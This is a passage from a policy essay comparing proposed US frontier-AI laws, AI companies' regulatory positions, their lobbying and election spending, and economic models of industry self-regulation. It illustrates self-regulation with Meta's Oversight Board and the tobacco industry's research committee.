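| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who evaluates the models? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What must a developer do before release? | Meet transparency duties, but no binding federal safety standards | Get approval | Let the evaluators test the model and meet government safety standards |
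| How could the government stop a model? | Emergency order | Withhold approval | Block the release, or issue an emergency order |
| Stage | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan on the revised bill. Under the July version, any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have had to publish a report on each new model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). If the company also had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, it would have had to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.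 At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have needed a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures continuously.

If the verification organisation decided that the model in the biological-weapons example posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days after making a preliminary finding. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

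Breaking one of these orders would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $300 million over a month, which is what the company in the earlier example would gain by launching early. Deliberate violations would also be crimes, which should worry executives more than the fine. The company would risk only $1 million a day, or $30 million over the month, for ignoring its framework when no emergency order was in place.

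The July version also left a large value judgement to the verification organisation, which would have had to assess whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Hadfield and Clark want a democratic government to make this kind of choice. The new regulator could have narrowed the verifier's discretion with detailed rules, but the text itself did not specify how to weigh risks against benefits.

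Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring a licence for each advanced model. Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to new models. A statute would add published criteria and duties that a later president could not simply drop. But the regulator would still rely on private organisations to evaluate the models, so the quality of a licence would depend heavily on how well the regulator supervised those organisations.

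Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors published an outline in November and, according to Targeted News Service, released the draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. Developers would also be liable if their models did something unintended that harmed outsiders.

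The draft would also let CAISI, the government's model-testing office, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or the resources a developer puts into building them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers address the race problem more directly than anything in the other two bills, because a public agency could order every developer to slow down at once. CAISI would have to measure capabilities well enough to enforce such a limit, and its decisions would be worth billions of dollars to the companies it regulated.

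None of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier-safety transparency, audits and incident reports. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal override of state law. ARI and its allies wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and Jacobs describes SAFE the same way. Under that approach, a developer might face a federal evaluation and several sets of state reports for the same model, but a weak federal law could not override stronger protections in California.

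SAFE would also take a long time to come into force. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day of its release, most of it would not have applied until June 2028. In practice, it will take longer. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next Congress.

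## How companies, officials and the public rank the options

By summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all asked the federal government to regulate frontier AI. OpenAI wrote that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and Quartz (2026) quoted Anthropic's call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Their plans differ most over what a regulator could do to a company that wanted to launch a dangerous model.

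### Three plans from June 2026

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers of the largest models test them for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. A government agency could seek penalties from a developer that skipped the tests, with larger penalties for companies with higher global revenue.

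Anthropic was less definite about stopping a launch. One option it listed was a ban on new releases until the developer had corrected a violation. It also listed ways to restrain the agency, by requiring it to sue the developer instead of acting on its own authority, or by barring it from relying on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic said legislators could begin with "a lighter-touch model". Congress could therefore follow Anthropic's advice by passing either a strong law or a fairly weak one.

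OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) was clearer on this point and more favourable to developers. CAISI, the government's model-testing office, would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff and equipment. It could recommend safeguards but not block a launch. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Even if CAISI confirmed the danger of the model that scores badly on a biological-weapons test three weeks before launch, the company could publish the finding, explain its response and release the model.

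Google preferred its FARO, the supervised industry body that would begin with audits of whether developers had followed their own procedures. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as "voluntary". Google would also keep everyday uses of AI, such as chatbots, outside the new body's remit and leave them largely to existing law. Tech Policy Press objects that Google is thereby helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

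| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees developers? | A government agency | CAISI | An industry-funded body under a federal agency |
| Can anyone stop a launch? | Possibly the agency, perhaps only through a court | No | No explicit power |
| Who sees the outside findings? | The public, with some redactions | The public, through the developer | The industry-funded body, in confidence |
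| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless Congress passes a rigorous federal law | Congress overrides those on frontier safety | The federal government leads on national security |

The disagreement over state laws may matter as much as the one over blocking launches. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the common core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, add a role for CAISI, and then stop states from regulating the same risks. It called this "reverse federalism". Anthropic wanted states to keep their full powers until a federal law at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

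### What leaders and officials said later

The companies' positions changed during the year. In September, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would put outside evaluators inside the largest developers, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The July version of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, which OpenAI's June plan did not. Later in September, Sam Altman promised the UN Security Council that his company would slow down and asked for common standards within and between countries, Stan reported.

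Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access" to the companies they checked. Elon Musk suggested that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. The testers would understand the technology and have a strong incentive to find a rival's faults. But companies would have to show unreleased products to competitors, including some in China, where American developers accuse laboratories of copying their models.

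The White House's preference is less clear. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the administration had spent months dismissing the national-security risks of AI before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and its main interest in the subject had been overriding state safety laws. In June it put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks of new models, whereas OpenAI wanted civilian scientists to do this (*In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, SiliconANGLE, 2026). By the time the September accord was signed, the administration's terms for the industry were to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", in Basu's summary.

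Even then, the president had not ruled out a larger role for the state. He planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

Trump's praise for self-policing suggests that he ranks company self-governance first. But in June his administration was worried enough to force Anthropic to disable two models. Its conduct fits a preference for voluntary rules in normal times and presidential discretion in emergencies. A statute would limit that discretion, which may be one reason the administration has been slow to ask for one.

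### What the public wants

Polls show wide support for regulation and little trust in the people who would carry it out. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, 21% worried more that it would go too far, and the rest were unsure. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

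In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Respondents chose the rules by 80% to 9%. The wording slightly favors the rules, because it includes data security, which almost everybody wants, and does not specify how much slower development would be. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

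None of these questions included a choice between an agency, a supervised industry body and a licensed private regulator. Someone who wants more regulation but doubts the government's competence could reasonably support any of the three. The answers do suggest public opposition to letting companies set their own rules. They predate the break-ins of 2026, and opinion may have hardened since.

More recent evidence mostly concerns data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who oppose data centres because of noise or electricity bills may have no view on who should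 test AI models for risks such as helping someone make biological weapons.

### Laws the companies backed and fought

A company's response to a bill that is close to passing is usually better evidence of its preferences than a white paper. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

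The next year California passed the much milder SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code of practice or agreed to federal testing. By June 2026 OpenAI was recommending SB 53 as part of the basis for a national law.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

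Except for Meta, the large developers have mostly accepted laws that require what they already do, and several have resisted laws that require much more. Legislatures have tended to pass the first kind. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it was willing to accept SB 1047. It has also benefited from a reputation for caution, so it has less to lose than Meta from supporting strict laws.

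### Lobbying

OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. That is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of the year.

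These lobbying totals show how much the companies care about Washington, but not whether they support or oppose regulation. American disclosure forms list the subjects and bills a company lobbied on but don't require it to state its position. The totals also cover subjects as varied as data centres and chip exports. Anthropic is one of the biggest spenders and has asked for binding rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

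### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides on AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

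Leading the Future's main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million together. The network claimed to have raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure includes affiliated groups, one of which is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on federal filings, counts $80.8 million for the network's super PACs.

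Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the other network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections. However, a large gift for other purposes can free up other donors' money for campaigning. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PACs. Meta has its own committees.

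The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether voters wanted regulation, but the race gave other legislators reason to fear that sponsoring an AI safety law could bring millions of dollars in attack advertising.

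After that, the industry became more careful. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. But Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Brockman's funding of Leading the Future is ambiguous evidence of OpenAI's position. He gave the money as an individual, and a company does not control its president's donations. OpenAI also supports mandatory evaluations and yearly audits, which go beyond light regulation. But its own blueprint includes Leading the Future's central demand, a federal override of state law. Anthropic's gifts match its stated position more closely. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting policies that would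 benefit its business. The gifts could reflect both its stated position and its business interests.

### How the alternatives change a company's ranking

A company that says it supports regulation is comparing it with an alternative, and that alternative can change even if the company's interests don't. If no law is expected, a developer will probably rank its own rules first, because it can change them when they become expensive.

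Companies compare the options differently once states begin to legislate. Suppose that complying with each state's law costs a developer $2 million a year, and that complying with a stricter federal law that overrode the state laws would cost $30 million. The developer would prefer three state laws, at $6 million, to the federal law, but would prefer the federal law to fifty state laws, at $100 million. Only a few states have frontier-safety laws so far, and those laws are similar, so the present burden is modest. The companies asking for an override are mainly worried about what other states might do.

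Some companies may want strict rules because their rivals could not afford them. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big companies do not need to capture regulations that they originated. It is fair to suspect this motive whenever an industry leader asks for costly rules, but the suspicion fits some proposals better than others. Anthropic's plan would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, so it would not burden an ordinary start-up.

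The remaining case is a company that fears its rivals more than the regulator. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to be careful or go fast. The numbers are each company's gains.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and only 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and nothing by being careful. A is therefore better off going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

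If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that goes fast, going fast against a careful rival earns 4 minus 2, which is less than the 3 from being careful. Going fast against a fast rival earns 1 minus 2, which is less than the 0 from being careful. Both companies are therefore careful, each gets 3, and neither is penalized. Any certain penalty above 1 has this effect, because going fast is worth 1 more than being careful whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to be above 4.

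A company that cares only about profit can sincerely want a regulator to threaten it with penalties, provided that its rival faces them too. If the penalty applied only to the company, it would be careful, its rival would go fast, and the company would get nothing, which is worse for it than having no rule. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 follows this pattern. In February it withdrew its own guarantee to hold back dangerous models, and in June it asked for binding rules on every large developer.

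The companies might also manage without a regulator if they face the same choice repeatedly. A could promise to be careful as long as B is, and to go fast forever after B's first breach. With these numbers, this promise would keep B careful if B values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. But A has to see what B is doing, and safety testing is mostly hidden. The promise also fails if one company thinks a single breakthrough could win the race outright, because it would then expect no later round to matter.

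A company that is behind may prefer that both companies go fast. B might value mutual caution at only 0.5 if it would keep B in second place, less than the 1 it gets when both go fast. B would then oppose a rule that A supports. Meta may see itself as being in B's position, though that is a guess about its motives.

The table also covers only the two companies. The same numbers could apply to two firms deciding whether to keep prices high or undercut each other, and in that case the public would want them to compete. A rule that both developers like may protect people from dangerous models, protect the developers' profits, or do both.

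### When a voluntary scheme replaces a law

Companies may also adopt voluntary rules to make a binding law less likely, which is known as forestalling regulation. Some supporters of self-regulation recommend it for this reason. Aram Gavoor, a law professor, wrote that companies regulate themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, quoted him with approval and described his approach as nearly "a get-out-of-jail-free card".

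If a voluntary scheme makes a law less likely, whether the public loses depends on how good the scheme is. Suppose a proposed law would cost companies 100 and benefit the public by 100, and has a 50% chance of passing. On average, the companies lose 50 and the public gains 50. The companies then start a voluntary scheme, legislators lose interest, and the law's chance of passing falls to 10%. If the law passes anyway, it replaces the scheme.

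The companies now face a 10% chance of paying 100 and a 90% chance of paying for the scheme. Their average cost is 10 plus 0.9 times the cost of the scheme, which is below 50 if the scheme costs less than about 44. By the same arithmetic, the public gains only if the scheme delivers benefits of more than about 44.

| | No scheme | Scheme costs 20, delivers 20 | Scheme costs 20, delivers 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
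| Companies' average cost | 50 | 28 | 28 |
| Public's average benefit | 50 | 28 | 64 |

In the middle column, the companies save 22 and the public loses 22. In the last column, both are better off because the companies have found a cheaper way to provide most of the law's benefits. This is possible because developers know their systems better than legislators do. But the companies save the same amount in both columns, so when they try to forestall a law, they gain nothing more by choosing the better scheme unless legislators can tell the two apart.

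The companies' limit is also lower if the law was unlikely in the first place. If the scheme cut the law's chance from 5% to 1%, for example, it would be worth adopting only if it cost less than about 4.

The example assumes that a voluntary scheme makes a law less likely, but it can also make one more likely. California used the companies' own safety frameworks as a model for SB 53. A scheme that delivers little at first may still help the public by showing legislators what to require.

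### Two economic models

John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett published the best-known model of forestalling in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In the model, which they wrote with pollution in mind, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and campaign for a law, which takes money and effort. If they do, they and the companies compete to influence how strict the law will be.

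Companies can keep consumers out of politics by voluntarily giving them just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worth the cost. For example, suppose a law is worth 30 to consumers and campaigning for it costs them 10. (This example simplifies the model by assuming that the campaign is certain to succeed.) If the companies provide benefits worth 20, consumers have no reason to campaign, because they would still be left with 20 after paying for the campaign and winning.

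Maxwell and his colleagues show that, under certain conditions, self-regulation of this kind leaves both companies and consumers no worse off, after accounting for the cost of influencing policy. They also found that companies cut their toxic chemical releases more where membership of conservation groups had grown, which suggests that the companies were responding to the threat of a law.

This result is more favourable than the middle column of the table because consumers in the model know what they are getting and campaign if it is too little, and because the clean-up lasts. A filter on a chimney usually stays there after the threat of legislation has passed, but a developer can amend its safety framework a month later. Outsiders can also measure smoke more easily than they can judge whether a company has tested a model properly.

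The model also suggests how election spending and voluntary promises could work together. If campaigning for the law cost consumers 25 instead of 10, the companies would need to provide only 5 to keep them from campaigning. An $8 million campaign against a legislator who wrote a safety law makes it politically riskier for others to follow him. If it works, the industry can promise less. Public First's spending has the opposite effect because it makes supporting regulation less risky for legislators.

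In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty modelled how strictly an industry body would enforce rules against its own members. The members are financial agents who handle customers' money and might cheat them. The industry body chooses how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, aiming to make its members as well off as possible. The agents compete for customers, who understand the risk of being cheated.

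DeMarzo and his colleagues found that the body enforces less strictly than customers would like. When enforcement is weak, customers have to leave an agent a larger share of the gains to make honesty worthwhile. Competition cannot remove that extra share, because a customer who paid less would give the agent a reason to cheat. Like the Nasdaq dealers, competing agents can therefore all profit from lax enforcement, even if none intends to cheat.

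They then added a government that cares about customers and can investigate on its own. The industry body becomes stricter in response, but only enough to give the government no reason to step in. An observer would see the industry doing all the enforcement and might conclude that the government was unnecessary, even though the threat of government action caused much of that enforcement.

The harms from frontier AI fit this model imperfectly, and the differences weaken the case for an industry body. A customer who fears fraud can demand better terms or go elsewhere, but most victims of an AI-assisted epidemic would never have bought anything from the developer. The body would also have less to fear from a government that could not judge its tests. The planned Standards Authority has no supervisor, so its members would have to fear something else, such as lawsuits, losing large customers,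 or Congress.

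## Do companies want oversight that looks independent but does not bind?

An industry body with no supervisor might restrain its members, or it might mainly make them look restrained. Griffin (2023), in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, warned that without penalties or a watchdog, the companies' promises at the White House were "nothing more than a handshake agreement". Griffin works for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The general form of this suspicion has four premises:

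1. Visible oversight earns a company trust and weakens the demand for a law.
2. Oversight that can compel the company costs it more than oversight that cannot, and the company cannot end it at will.
3. Customers, voters and legislators often cannot tell the two kinds apart.
4. Companies usually choose the cheaper way to get a benefit.

If all four are true, a company will tend to prefer a body that looks independent but cannot compel it.

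The premise about cost is the strongest. A body with the power to forbid things will sometimes forbid something profitable, and the company will most want to be rid of it when its decisions cost the most. The premise about trust is weaker. A year after the 2023 White House commitments, most Americans still had little or no confidence in AI companies, and in 2025 California made the companies' voluntary frameworks a legal duty. Whether outsiders can tell strong oversight from weak depends on who they are. A legislator's staff can read a body's charter, but very few people can judge the quality of its safety tests. The last premise leaves out executives who care about safety for its own sake.

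Suppose that public trust is worth $100 million a year to a developer. An advisory panel costs $10 million, while a body that could delay launches would cost $150 million, mostly in lost sales. If the public trusts both equally, the developer gains $90 million from the panel and would lose $50 million from the stronger body. Now suppose the public learns that the panel cannot bind the developer and stops trusting it. The panel would then lose the developer $10 million and the stronger body would still lose it $50 million, so exposing the panel's weakness leads the developer to set up neither body rather than the stronger one.

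If the stronger body also delays the developer's rivals, the developer loses fewer sales. If that reduced its cost to $60 million, it would gain $40 million from a body that could stop it. The argument is therefore stronger for a company deciding alone than for one facing the race problem.

### How a company keeps control of its overseer

A developer might set up a safety council of eminent scientists but let it review only models already on sale. If, a year later, a new model scored badly on a biological-weapons test three weeks before launch, the council would have no say over that launch, however willing its members were to challenge the company.

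The company might also appoint the members for a year at a time and fund the council with a yearly grant. Scientists who wanted to stay would then have a reason to avoid findings the company disliked. Or the company might let the council examine the model but require it to report in confidence. Management could then announce that independent experts had reviewed the model, which would be true even if all of them had advised against releasing it.

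A company can also adopt a sound procedure and carry on as before. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations need outsiders to regard them as properly run, so they adopt the departments, job titles and procedures that outsiders expect, whether or not these help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, managers keep it for show and let their staff do what the job seems to require. They also avoid close inspection, which would reveal the gap between the procedure and the work. Meyer and Rowan called this separation "decoupling".

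Decoupling can happen without a plan to deceive. A developer might in good faith require a safety reviewer to sign a form before every launch. But if the reviewer receives the form the evening before a launch that the company has already advertised, the reviewer will probably sign it, and an auditor who checks the files will find a signature for every model.

In 2001, James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many large American companies had announced programmes to buy back their own shares, which investors like, and then had not carried them out. This happened more often where top executives had more power over the board. Investors can later look up how many shares a company bought, but outsiders have no comparable figure for how carefully an AI developer reviewed a model.

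### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known overseer that a technology company has created for itself. It reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Mark Zuckerberg announced it in 2018, when the company was facing criticism over privacy and hate speech. His stated reason, which Meta's *further asked questions* repeats, was that the company should not decide so many important questions of speech and safety by itself. The Board took its first cases in 2020 and by 2025 had 21 members from around the world.

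Meta set real limits on its own control over the Oversight Board. It funds the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. Under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta appoints the trustees, but a committee of the Board chooses new members and the trustees confirm them. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) named a Delaware trust company as an additional corporate trustee.

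The Board's strongest power is over individual posts. A user who has lost an appeal to Meta can ask the Board to take the case. If it does, a panel of five decides whether the post stays up, and Meta must comply within seven days unless that would break the law. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) let Meta edit a ruling only to protect people's privacy. No statute requires Meta to follow these rules. A law article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, notes that the rulings "technically bind no one", although they have real effects.

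People post billions of items on Meta's platforms every day, so a ruling on one of them matters much less than the rules and software that deal with the rest. The Board can only recommend changes to those rules and software. Meta has to reply publicly within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendations. The bylaws also exclude some services, including WhatsApp and Messenger, from the Board's review unless Meta decides otherwise.

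Meta can also decline the Board's requests for information, for instance if it judges that the Board does not reasonably need the information. In 2021 the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and sent the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven of them, including some about how its design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

Meta has nevertheless carried out 75% of the Oversight Board's more than 300 recommendations, according to the Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. Some of them changed what users could post. After Meta accepted that an Iranian protest slogan was political rhetoric and not a death threat, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the pages and accounts that the Board measured. Other recommendations concerned "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users extra reviews before Meta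 removed their posts. Meta cut the time it took to resolve most of these reviews by 96%.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret because it gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change to an important rule, and because the Board may favour recommendations that it expects Meta to accept. The Board has also asked for the data Meta uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rules on violence, but Meta has not provided it. The Board learned about the problems with cross-check only after a whistleblower had exposed the programme.

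On 7 January 2025, Meta showed the limits of the Oversight Board's advisory role by changing its content rules without consulting the Board. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, relaxed its rules on hate speech, and stopped looking proactively for many kinds of violation, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* recounts. These were probably the most important changes to Meta's content rules since the Board began work. In April, the Board complained in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

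The Board judges posts largely by Meta's own policies, so when Meta changed those policies, it also changed the standard the Board would judge it by. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argued that the Board was itself becoming more permissive towards harmful speech. That would be a worrying sign of influence, but the article relied on only the first six decisions after the change.

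Later that year, Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on replacing fact-checkers abroad with Community Notes, which are corrections that users write. According to the Board's *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*, Meta asked which factors to consider when deciding whether to leave any country out of the expansion. It did not ask whether to expand at all. The Board answered in March 2026 that expansion could endanger human rights in repressive or divided countries. The Buenos Aires Times reported in *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* that Meta was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries by September.

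Funding has become the Board's other weakness. Meta had spent more than $200 million on it by early 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*, which cites TheWrap. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, was referring fewer cases to it, and might stop paying after 2028. The following month, the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would keep it running through 2028. Reuters put the sum at $13 million, compared with the $30 million or more a year that Meta had promised in 2024.

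The Board could depend less on Meta if it worked for other companies as well. It has tried to arrange this, but Meta has so far declined to go ahead, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

Despite this, the Board still criticises Meta publicly. On 20 October 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) criticised the company for removing the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during his country's election. It added that Meta still published no measures of how well its election policies worked.

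### The tobacco companies' research committee

By late 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and scientists had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. The heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public-relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers.

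The companies wrote that they considered people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay for research into every aspect of tobacco and health through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would lead the research, and an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette industry would guide it. The companies kept much of this promise, at least literally. Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who had led a national cancer charity, became the scientific director. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent close to $300 million on grants over four decades.

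The public learned what the companies were doing behind this front mainly through lawsuits, which forced them to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the companies had conspired to defraud the public about the dangers of smoking. She found that they had known of those dangers for decades while denying them, and had used the committee to prolong a scientific controversy that the evidence had largely settled. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

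The committee did this mainly through its choice of subjects. It funded much sound research on the basic biology of cancer, but little that directly tested whether cigarettes caused it. The companies could then tell the public that the question needed more study and that they were paying for it. Their lawyers also chose separate "special projects", which bypassed the scientific advisers and often helped to prepare witnesses for lawsuits. A 1978 Philip Morris memo described the committee as having begun as an industry "shield".

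The individual scientists were mostly honest. In a 1989 survey of the Council's grant-holders, most of those who replied agreed that smoking was addictive and caused fatal diseases. Their honesty did not protect the public, because the committee had rarely asked them the question that mattered. An excellent team of AI evaluators could likewise fail to protect the public if a developer asked them about everything except the most dangerous capability.

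The companies closed the Council after 44 years, following a 1998 settlement with 46 states. Congress required a warning label on cigarette packets in 1965 but did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco until 2009. The committee was only partly to blame for the delay, because smoking was popular and the companies lobbied hard.

### Why the same conduct fits different motives

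The tobacco case is unusual because the courts obtained direct evidence of what the companies intended. Nobody has comparable evidence about Meta. Wong notes that some people regard the Oversight Board as public relations, but a sincere company might have built much the same thing. The First Amendment sharply limits what Congress can order a platform to publish or remove, so a company that honestly wanted an outside check on these decisions could not simply wait for a law. Zuckerberg also publicly asked governments for new internet rules in 2019, while his company was designing the Board.

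AI developers can make a similar defence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for federal oversight of their standards body before deciding to go ahead without it, and Anthropic was willing to accept a strict California bill in 2024. Companies that want a law and cannot get one have good reason to set up private oversight in the meantime.

The appearance argument can also explain almost anything a company does. Its defenders can take a powerless private body as confirmation, and can say of a body with some power that a powerless one would have fooled nobody. The second claim has some merit, since an overseer that never embarrassed its founder would soon stop looking independent. It suggests that a company interested mainly in appearances would give its overseer power over small matters and keep control of large ones. Meta's arrangement fits that description, but it also fits a company that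 sincerely wanted help with hard cases and never meant to hand over its business decisions.

Setting up a private oversight body is weak evidence that a company is sincere about oversight, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or interested only in appearances. If 70% of sincere companies and 80% of the others would set up a private body, then learning that the company has done so lowers the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 47%. Suppose instead that the company gives an outside body the power to stop its launches, which 40% of sincere companies would do but only 5% of the others. The chance that it is sincere then rises to 89%. Better evidence comes from conduct that an insincere company would have strong reason to avoid.

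### Four tests

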